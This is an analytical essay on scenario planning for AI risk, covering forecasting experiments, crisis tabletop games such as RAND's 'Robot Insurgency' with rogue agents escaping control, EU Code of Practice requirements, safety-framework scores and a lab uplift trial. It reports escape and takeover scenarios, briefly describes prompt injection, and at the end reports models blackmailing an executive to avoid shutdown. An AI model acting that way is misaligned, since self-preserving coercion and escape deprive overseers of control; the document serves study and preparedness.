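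In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training module took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change, and not to repeat the mistake Tetlock's experts had made of giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and similar errors.

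The researchers also had some people work alone, some work alone but with access to the spread of other people's forecasts (the "crowd" rows below), and some work in teams. In the second year, they dropped scenario training because they kept only the most effective methods, and they added teams of "superforecasters", the 60 best performers from the first year.

The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so their scores run from 0 (best) to 2. For a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score of the version that counts only one outcome.

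| Year and group | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, crowd | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, crowd | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Year 1, crowd | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Year 1, team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
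| Year 1, team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Year 1, team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, alone | None | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, alone | Probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, team | None | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, team | Probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecasters | Not listed separately | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Scenario training made people more accurate than no training, and probability training helped more. Both differences were statistically significant across the first year. The simple average of each group's nine first-year scores (lower is better) was 0.36 with no training, 0.34 with scenario training and 0.31 with probability training, an improvement of about 5% for scenarios and 13% for probability. Scenario training helped most in the first week, when people had the least news to go on. In the last week, teams with scenario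 training did slightly worse than teams with none.

Training also improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Trained forecasters were less overconfident than untrained ones. So scenario work doesn't have to make people's probability estimates worse. The obvious difference from Tetlock's earlier exercise is that this training included warnings. The experiment can't show whether the warnings or the imagined futures caused the improvement, because the same people received both.

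One question from the first year shows why a fair test needs many questions. It asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate of such events, and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Anyone who judged the methods by this question alone would have chosen the worse method, and an official planning for a rare AI catastrophe may never have more than one case to judge by.

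### How worse probabilities can go with better choices

More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better decisions, even when no scenarios are involved. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses classic examples from fisheries management to show that choosing the model with the most accurate forecasts can lead to worse real-world outcomes. The quality of a decision depends on the consequences of forecasting errors as well as their size.

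Suppose a company can test its agents on an ordinary network or pay $6 million more for a sealed one. A break-out would cost $100 million, and the sealed network would certainly prevent it. If the company cares only about the average cost, the sealed network is worth buying when the chance of a break-out on the ordinary network is above 6%.

Suppose the true chance is 10%. One manager, who has studied how often such things happen, says 5%. Her colleague, who has just come from a scenario workshop, says 30%. She is the better forecaster: over many similar cases, her Brier score on the one-outcome scale would average 0.0925 and his 0.13. But she would turn down the $6 million sealed network and accept an expected loss of $10 million, while his fear would lead him to make the right choice and buy it.

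If the true chance were 2%, he would be spending $6 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million, and she would be right to refuse. An error in a probability changes a decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. In this example, overestimating the risk can waste at most $6 million, but underestimating it could lose the company $100 million to save $6 million. A method that exaggerates dangers can therefore do well on average when protection is cheap compared with the harm.

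Paying attention to a bad future makes people protect themselves against it, which helps a fishery manager choose a robust strategy. It may also make that future seem more likely, which worsens a forecaster's score. These two effects could explain how Gong and colleagues and Tetlock can both be right.

The exaggeration does more damage when officials have to rank many dangers, because workshops usually cover only a few dangers in detail. If a workshop covers five out of twenty, those five may rise in the ranking just because someone told a story about them. If it made all twenty seem 50% more likely, their order would stay the same and the agency would only spend too much in total. An agency can reduce this problem by using the stories to test its plans and getting the probabilities from people who didn't take part in the workshop, as Carpenter and colleagues propose with their underwriters.

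### How far the results apply to AI governance

The conjunction fallacy probably affects judgements about AI policy in much the same way as other judgements. It appeared in both students and professional analysts, on questions about heart attacks, oil and diplomacy. Experience with scenarios didn't protect the forecasters in Istanbul, so there is no obvious reason it would protect people who write about AI.

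The fishery result is harder to transfer to AI governance. A fishery manager can use a model of the fish population to work out how a catch limit would perform in each future. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) examines a method that relies even more on such models. In this method, a scenario is a set of future conditions in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals, and analysts use statistics to find these sets. An official considering a licensing law for AI has no comparable model of how companies, rival states and the AI systems themselves would respond. She may pay more attention to the worst case and still misjudge which law would help if it happened.

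The tournament's questions closed after a few months, and the forecasters saw their scores. AI policy often concerns events years away, and nobody can score those forecasts until enough time has passed. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts with much longer horizons and found that accuracy fell faster on topics where experts had no advantage in short-range forecasts either. Training might still help with questions about next year's AI incidents, but the tournament offers little evidence on whether it helps with questions about 2040. Even for short-range forecasts, Tetlock thought practice mattered more than training in the long run, though he said in a class published by Edge (2015) that about an hour of training had produced roughly a 10% improvement.

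The transport workshops are the closest match to government work on AI. Their participants were experts, the decisions had consequences over decades, and a public agency intended to use the answers. But the experts were not accountable for their recommendations and used the scenarios only once, whereas a ministry might use the same set for years. The workshops also suggest that scenarios are least likely to change judgements people are already confident in. Experts changed only about 36% of the judgements they had initially held with the highest confidence, compared with 56% of all judgements at the state department and 71% at the port. Many people in AI policy hold firm views about how dangerous the technology is, so a workshop may mostly influence those who are undecided.

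None of these studies tested people who make AI policy. A direct experiment could randomly assign officials to a scenario workshop, a set of forecasts or an ordinary briefing of the same length, and then give them all the same decision about a dangerous model. Researchers would need to measure each outcome separately, for example by counting the new failure modes officials listed, asking how sure they were, having outside experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them, and scoring the probabilities officials gave for events due within a year. They would also need many workshops, because officials who spend a day in the same room influence each other. Ten workshops of twelve people would provide closer to ten independent results than 120.

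## Rehearsing an AI crisis in tabletop exercises

Managers can judge the risk of a break-out correctly and still not know who is allowed to switch the agent off when one happens. A tabletop exercise can reveal this gap, which experiments on judgement miss, because its players have to agree on what to do rather than only choose or estimate.

### How an exercise runs

The organisers first decide what they want to find out, because that determines who should take part. To learn how quickly an AI company could stop an escaped agent, for example, they need to invite the people who would have to stop it. A facilitator leads the discussion, and a note-taker records what people decide and why.

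The opening situation includes only what the players would know at that moment. In the story of the escaping agent, that is the victim firm's phone call. The facilitator then releases injects, which *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) describes as prewritten messages that give the players new information and move the scenario forward. One inject might be a log showing that the intruder came from the company's own test network, and another might be a journalist's request for comment within half an hour. Each one forces a decision, such as whether to stop one agent or every test the company is running.

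*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises ranging from discussion games that last an hour or two to full-scale wargames that can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Exercises also differ in what happens after a decision. In the simplest ones, the next event is the same whatever the players choose. In others, the facilitator or a separate team of umpires works out the consequences. Fixed events take less work to run and let organisers compare groups that faced the same crisis, but players may never find out that they made a bad decision.

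Afterwards, the organisers write an after-action report on what worked, what failed and what should change. Its recommendations are most useful when they are specific enough for someone to check later whether they were carried out, which "communication should improve" is not. A useful entry might record that the company's lawyer and its head of security each thought the other could order a shutdown, that they took 40 minutes to discover that neither could, and that the chief executive will give someone the authority by 1 March.

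### Practising a plan and looking for one

In some exercises, participants practise an existing plan. Students in Borchers and colleagues' study played a team that responds to computer break-ins, and had about 90 minutes to reach up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a suspicious internet address. The organisers knew what a competent team should do, so they could record whether each team did it.

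Other exercises explore a problem for which nobody has a plan. If the players disagree about whether to disconnect a country's power stations from the internet, the organisers have no agreed answer to judge them against. The exercise instead gives the organisers a list of questions the players couldn't answer and tools they wished they had. Much of the work on AI crises is still at this stage. In July 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) was still making the case for developing emergency protocols for when human overseers fail to restrain an AI system.

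An exploratory exercise can produce a plan for later groups to practise. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought together more than 50 people from government and industry to work through a simulated security incident involving an AI system. In January 2025, it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents, based on that exercise and a second one. A later exercise could test whether companies and officials follow the guide.

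Failure also means something different in each kind of exercise. When a team departs from a written plan, either the team needs training or the plan needs changing. When players in an exploratory game can't find a good response, they may have found a real gap in a country's defences, or the designers may have written a crisis nobody could solve.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

The largest published series of AI crisis games comes from RAND, which calls them "Day After AGI" exercises. They adapt an older RAND method in which players confront a crisis and then consider what their government should have done beforehand. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", beginning in spring 2025. They expect governments to make much of their AGI policy in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate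 for them all in advance.

The players take the roles of the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and asks the players to agree on a recommendation. The game takes two hours, and the players don't have to prepare. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that is otherwise much like the present.

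In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have established that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players have to decide what to do now and review what they recommended a week earlier.

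In every run, the players' recommendations depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt a Chinese move elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government that mobilised against China in the first week could therefore have wrecked cooperation it needed a week later. The players looked for measures that made sense in all three cases, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications.

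Players also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which machines those were, who operated them or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. Some proposed physical off switches, since a command sent over the network might not work on a compromised machine. Players in two of the runs raised concerns about security and civil rights if such switches became widespread.

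By the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, but nobody was sure how. Players suggested everything from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics. Every group wanted a back channel to Beijing already in place. In two runs, the players argued about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, which might slow the agents or destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery.

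In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet links that the response relied on. An exercise can expose gaps like this in a written plan because players have to explain how they would carry it out. If a plan calls for coordinating with the power companies, for example, someone has to explain how to reach them.

### What the players' judgements are evidence of

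The after-action report records what the players thought, so its value depends on who they were and what information the game gave them. Of the 50 players Smith and colleagues list, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the same run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The list of needs therefore reflects the views of policy analysts at least as much as those of people who have managed a national emergency.

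Many players concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. That conclusion follows largely from the scenario, in which the agents had already spread around the world before the players could act. The conclusion about attribution is stronger. Although the players wanted to identify the culprit because the designers had chosen to hide it, the conflict between confronting China and seeking its help would also exist in a real crisis, and readers can check that reasoning without relying on the players' judgment.

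The games provide weaker evidence about what the US government can do. Players said the government was poorly equipped to shut down machines selectively. They may well be right, but officials could test this directly by asking a few power companies to disconnect a named system and timing how long they take.

Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which some players can identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. If they randomly assigned similar groups to play with or without each advantage, they could find out which advantages change players' decisions. This would be better than asking players what they would like to have. Showing that the new decisions were better would also require a credible way to work out their consequences.

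### The rest of the RAND series

RAND has since reported on many more games. One report covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios, including "Cyber Surprise" and "Remote Control". Another covers 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" covers seven games, and the one on economic and social effects covers 26. The figures can't be added together because some games may appear in more than one report. For example, both sets of 26 include games that used a scenario called "Business and Civil Society", and their dates overlap.

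The economic games usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. In nearly all of them, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could help them. They worried that income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support, and that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist governments. They struggled to choose between adopting AI quickly, which might cause unrest at home, and slowing down, which might let China get ahead. RAND recommends emergency spending powers that legislators approve in advance and that take effect when job losses pass a set threshold.

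In the societal warfare games, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs through a covert information campaign, and physical attacks on AI facilities follow. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to act. They also saw that state and local officials might face the trouble first, without clear lines to federal agencies. According to RAND, players found that hostile messages succeed because their targets already distrust the government and AI companies, and that the messages don't have to be convincing. Because the players were former officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, this finding is only a hypothesis about how the public reacts to propaganda. Testing it would require studying the people who receive such messages.

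Agreement across many games is some evidence that a concern isn't peculiar to one group. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the games were independent, because the same institution wrote the scenarios, chose the players and decided what the note-takers should look for. In the economic games, RAND also used an AI tool to combine the notes and then reviewed the result, so the findings depend on how well the tool and the reviewers preserved unusual opinions.

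### Intelligence Rising

In *Intelligence Rising*, an older game about a race to build advanced AI, the players' choices do change what happens next. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing it in 2017. Players form four teams, two running governments and two running technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and decides how to spend its AI research budget. The teams commit to their choices without seeing each other's. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using each team's scores for money and for military, diplomatic and cyber power.

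Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw their lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most of them before today's AI agents existed. They report that races between teams were destabilising, that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep robust, and that cybersecurity was critical because rivals could steal what a leader had built. In most games, companies' technology advanced faster than governments could deal with its effects, and governments mostly made policy after problems had appeared.

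The rules help produce that last result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. A government limited to two actions a turn would also struggle to keep up with many new problems. It is more informative that players running governments were free to act early and usually did too little, even though most groups knew more about AI than the general public does.

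The lessons also come from three facilitators who helped create the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They shared their experiences along the way, so their agreement isn't three independent opinions. They had completed the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied more on memory for the rest. The players were often already interested in AI risk, and one stated purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The game is probably better at teaching people how a race might feel from inside than at showing how governments would behave in one.

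### Exercises for legislators and companies

In July 2026, members and staff of two committees of the US House of Representatives took part in an exercise at CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*, the scenario began with a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in 2027. Suspected Chinese cyberattacks then hit American ports, freight railways and airports to delay the movement of troops and supplies. Some of the attackers used AI to steal passwords, and others targeted AI systems themselves with prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the systems read. The players had to decide which networks to defend first and how to work with the private companies that run them, and to judge how far the conflict might escalate.

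US intelligence agencies do not think China plans to invade Taiwan in 2027. The exercise can still be useful, because officials would face many of the same decisions after an attack on the ports in another year or by another country. Legislators write the laws that determine who can direct the response, though they wouldn't direct it themselves. The best result would be a list of powers that the players needed but no agency had.

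AI companies are rehearsing too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. According to NDTV's summary of the report, *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, the scenarios include a swarm of agents escaping from a company's internal tests and a criminal finding a new way to misuse a public model. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable.

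Curi reports that the planning focuses on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. This is sensible for a company, and it could help legislators avoid a badly drafted emergency law. But it does more to prepare the company for hearings than to prepare anyone to restore the water supply, and a company that had prepared this way could still take hours to stop its agents.

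Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. Unlike the scenarios, this is a forecast, and people will be able to score it by October 2027 if they can agree on what counts as a major event.

### Whether rehearsal makes people better prepared

RAND claims that its games prepare players for a crisis as well as identifying concerns. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* page says that the centre has run hundreds of simulations and that they help players improve their decisions and "advance readiness". Rich Girven, who works on the series, calls preparedness "a discipline—one we must practice before the future arrives". The claim is plausible, since surgeons and pilots also practise for emergencies. Testing it would require measuring whether people respond faster after an exercise, whether they make different decisions, and whether their organisations fix the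 gaps they found.

Response time is the simplest of these to measure. A company with ten teams that might have to deal with an escaped agent could pick five at random to do a tabletop exercise. A few months later, it could give all ten an unannounced drill and time how long each takes to stop a harmless test agent. The drill should use a different scenario from the exercise, or the trained teams might be faster only because they remember the answer. The company should also count unnecessary shutdowns, because a team can respond quickly by switching everything off at the first alarm.

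Borchers and colleagues measured how 23 teams performed in exercises in the Czech Republic and Estonia in late 2024. Most of the 76 participants were students. The researchers rated the kind of thinking each milestone required, on a scale from remembering a fact to creating something new, and compared it with the most demanding thinking in the team's emails. A team scored 0 for a match, 1 if it was one level away and 2 if it was further away. Each extra point multiplied the odds of reaching the milestone by 0.65. A team with a 70% chance of success at a score of 0 would have a 60% chance at 1 and about a 50% chance at 2.

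The measure explained only about 4% of the variation in success. Borchers and colleagues also gave the worst score to any milestone with no emails, about a fifth of the total, though most of these were simple tasks that didn't need any. A statistical model that used the text of the emails and the record of each team's actions did better. About 80% of the time, it would rate a milestone that a team had reached as more likely to succeed than one that a team had missed. An instructor could use such a model to spot a struggling team. The model doesn't show whether a team that does well in the exercise will do well in a real attack, which a government paying for exercises needs to know.

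*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) provides better evidence that simulations can change decisions. Li, Das and Shirado worked for about 16 months with a university's emergency team on a computer simulation of a graduation ceremony, in which AI agents, eventually 13,000 of them, played the crowd in various emergencies. The team hadn't promised to use the results, but the results influenced its volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans. This wasn't a tabletop exercise, and a new procedure isn't necessarily better, but a changed procedure is stronger evidence of usefulness than participants saying afterwards that they learned a lot.

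Closing the gaps that an exercise exposes can be the hardest part, as Britain found with Exercise Cygnus. In October 2016, more than 950 people from government, the health service and local emergency bodies spent three days responding to an imagined influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons. One weakness was the capacity of social care for elderly and disabled people.

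After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and the government drew on it for the Coronavirus Act in 2020. But the government paused or slowed other preparations when it moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. According to evidence given to the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, officials had completed fewer than half of the exercise's 22 recommendations by June 2020, several months into the pandemic. Cygnus also shared the risk register's focus on influenza.

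Cygnus found serious weaknesses more than three years before they mattered, but fixing them required money, staff and ministers' attention, all of which other work also needed. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to measure preparedness by the number of exercises held. It would be more informative to count how many of the gaps found in each exercise remain a year later.

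RAND could study whether its "Robot Insurgency" games affected US preparations. Players asked for a way to shut down selected machines, communications that a rogue agent couldn't compromise, backups for critical infrastructure and a back channel to the Chinese government. A researcher could check each year which of these the United States has, and ask the officials responsible whether the games contributed.

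## Turning a scenario into a test of a model

A tabletop exercise tests how people would respond to a crisis, but it is based on the assumption that the AI model in the story could cause one. To check that assumption, a company has to work out which ability the story depends on, find a task that measures it, and decide before testing the model what it will do if the model does well.

### From an imagined outbreak to a test result

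The table follows this chain for biological misuse. The threshold is invented.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Imagined harm | A small group deliberately starts an outbreak |
| Threat model | The group has no laboratory training and relies on an AI model to get through the practical work |
| Necessary capability | The model can coach a novice through unfamiliar laboratory work |
| Measurable task | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model and some without |
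| Threshold | The model at least doubles the share of novices who succeed |
| Required response | The company releases the model only with safeguards that stop it from giving such coaching |

Every step in the table depends on an assumption that could be wrong. In the threat model, for example, the assumption is that the attackers are novices. A trained biologist wouldn't need coaching in basic technique but might want help with planning, and a trial with novices would reveal little about that kind of help.

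The next assumption is that the group can't succeed without the model's coaching. If the group could recruit a technician instead, a test showing that the model coaches badly would not rule out the attack. Even if the coaching is necessary, it may not be enough. The group would still need equipment, materials and a way to avoid attention, so a test showing that the model coaches well doesn't establish that the attack would work.

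The task may also fail to measure the capability. Written tests are cheap to run, and AI models have outscored experts on several that cover biology. But experts write the questions for many of these tests in technical language, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out. A novice using the same model may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

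A company that sets its threshold as a ratio, such as double the success rate without the model, needs to know that baseline rate before it can say how much harm the threshold allows. If 100 groups try and 0.1% would succeed without the model, doubling the rate adds an average of 0.1 successes. If 20% would succeed without it, doubling the rate adds an average of 20.

Finally, the response has to block the route in the threat model. Refusing dangerous questions does little good if someone steals the model and removes its safeguards, or if a rival's model gives the same help.

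### What the EU Code requires

The EU now asks companies to work through most of this chain. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Companies can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply.

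Measure 2.2 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to "develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for every systemic risk they have identified. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate. Every signatory's list of identified risks must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

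The measure is a single sentence and sets no minimum. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the intended purpose, so a company could argue that two short paragraphs on biological attacks are enough, while an official could ask for twenty detailed cases. The European Commission says signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by its AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. The taskforce would be a sensible place to agree on what a good scenario contains.

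Other parts of the Code require a company to base its risk modelling on the scenarios, specifying the pathways by which each harm could happen. The company then estimates how probable and severe each harm is, though a word such as "moderate" is enough. It also has to define measurable levels of risk, normally based on what the model can do, including at least one level the model hasn't reached. If the risk isn't acceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the company has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

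The scenarios also determine how hard the company has to test. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario. They have to be able to retrain the model if the scenario involves a team that can do so, but they can do much less if it involves only a careless amateur.

A company can skip some of the work, including tests by outside evaluators, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the company must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. A company that imagines few scenarios could easily meet this condition. As some protection against this, the new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from immaterial increases, and have no known differences likely to make it materially riskier.

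Officials therefore need to be able to judge whether a company's scenarios have kept up with its models. The independent experts who led the drafting doubted that the AI Office could do this. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that nobody at the office was responsible for following the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records.

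### How the companies' own policies scored

Companies had started writing such policies before the Code existed. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risks, and twelve did so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

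Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten between 4% and 29%. Meta did best because it published threat scenarios for each outcome it wanted to prevent. In one scenario, an AI system breaks into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help. According to Meta, this would require the ability to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. A reader can check whether that ability is necessary, and an evaluator can build a test for it. xAI set out five steps in the misuse of AI for biological or chemical weapons and identified the critical ones.

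Stelling and colleagues found that no company published probabilities or severities for its risk models. They also found little commitment to updating those risk models with what red teams discover.

The later links were weak too. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful. OpenAI was more specific about AI that improves itself. Its threshold is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Templates don't necessarily solve the problem. METR's template for companies defines an unacceptable level of risk as one that would be unacceptable without adequate safety measures. That definition is circular, so companies have to rely on the template's example thresholds and scenarios to judge what is unacceptable.

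No company scored above 50% for its commitment to stop development if it couldn't make a model safe enough. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also let the companies consider competitors' practices when judging their own safeguards. A model could then cross a threshold without triggering the planned response because a rival had already released something as dangerous. Companies can also remove thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, left them out.

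These scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a company could score badly despite careful private threat models or score well while ignoring its own policy. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes Anthropic's threat modelling as multi-layered. It maps actors, attack routes and harms, then examines how people could misuse the released model and how well the company has secured it. Stelling and colleagues still placed Anthropic below Meta and xAI on risk modelling because they gave credit only for what its framework contained.

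The scoring criteria are also demanding. Stelling and colleagues adapted them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the assessors. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies they scored. They disclose this and publish the reasons for every score. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they assessed, so its score describes an old version. The most useful comparison may be with the companies' own best work. A company that copied the strongest practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a lack of know-how can't fully explain the low scores.

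### A trial of one link

Before 2025, researchers mostly tested whether AI could help people write a plan for an attack. In RAND's 2024 study, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, teams of researchers played the role of hostile groups and planned a biological attack. Carpenter and colleagues report that using a language model made little difference to the teams, and ask whether the same teams would do better later. The models in the study are now outdated, and a written plan is not evidence that anyone could carry it out.

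Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with the practical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

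The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made novices less likely to succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

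The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such rare successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. A trial like this would usually miss an effect that many people would consider alarming.

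Results for individual tasks and steps gave more information. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The language-model group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that language models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

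The researchers' records suggest why the help was limited. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Two-fifths of the people with language models never uploaded an image to them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn a manual skill better by watching someone's hands than by reading about it.

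### Why the trial doesn't settle the scenario

The outbreak scenario has many steps, and the trial tested part of one. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so participants didn't have to find premises or obtain materials. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Even if everyone with a language model had finished the tasks, the trial would not have shown that a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project, let alone cause an outbreak.

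The low success rate also does not show that the scenario is impossible. Nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks, five of them without AI. Participants had eight weeks, worked four hours a day, and could not study the subject outside those hours. A determined group could spend longer, share the work, and keep the member who turned out to be good at it. The trial measured the average effect on a group of mostly young volunteers, while the scenario depends on what the most capable and persistent attackers could do. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the "worst-case frontier risk".

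The models have also changed. The trial began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, too late to help with most of the work. Hong and colleagues mention a newer specialised system, Biomni Lab, that makes fewer errors in analysing sequences, which the trial's models did badly. The result can't show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Repeating the trial with current models would show this, ideally with several hundred people or easier tasks so that more people finish.

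The trial did weaken one inference that companies and governments had relied on, that a model with high scores on written biology tests will greatly help novices in the laboratory. In a companion survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with language models. Both predictions were wrong, and the error was much larger for the group with language models. Anyone using expert estimates of uplift to quantify a scenario should expect errors of this size.

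### Staged evaluations of conduct

An uplift trial measures what a model could help a person do. For scenarios in which the model itself causes the harm, evaluators also need to know what it would do if it had the chance, so they put it in a constructed situation and observe its behavior.

The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. They gave 16 models from several companies control of email at invented firms, usually with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The models almost never tried blackmail when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the firm's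 plans.

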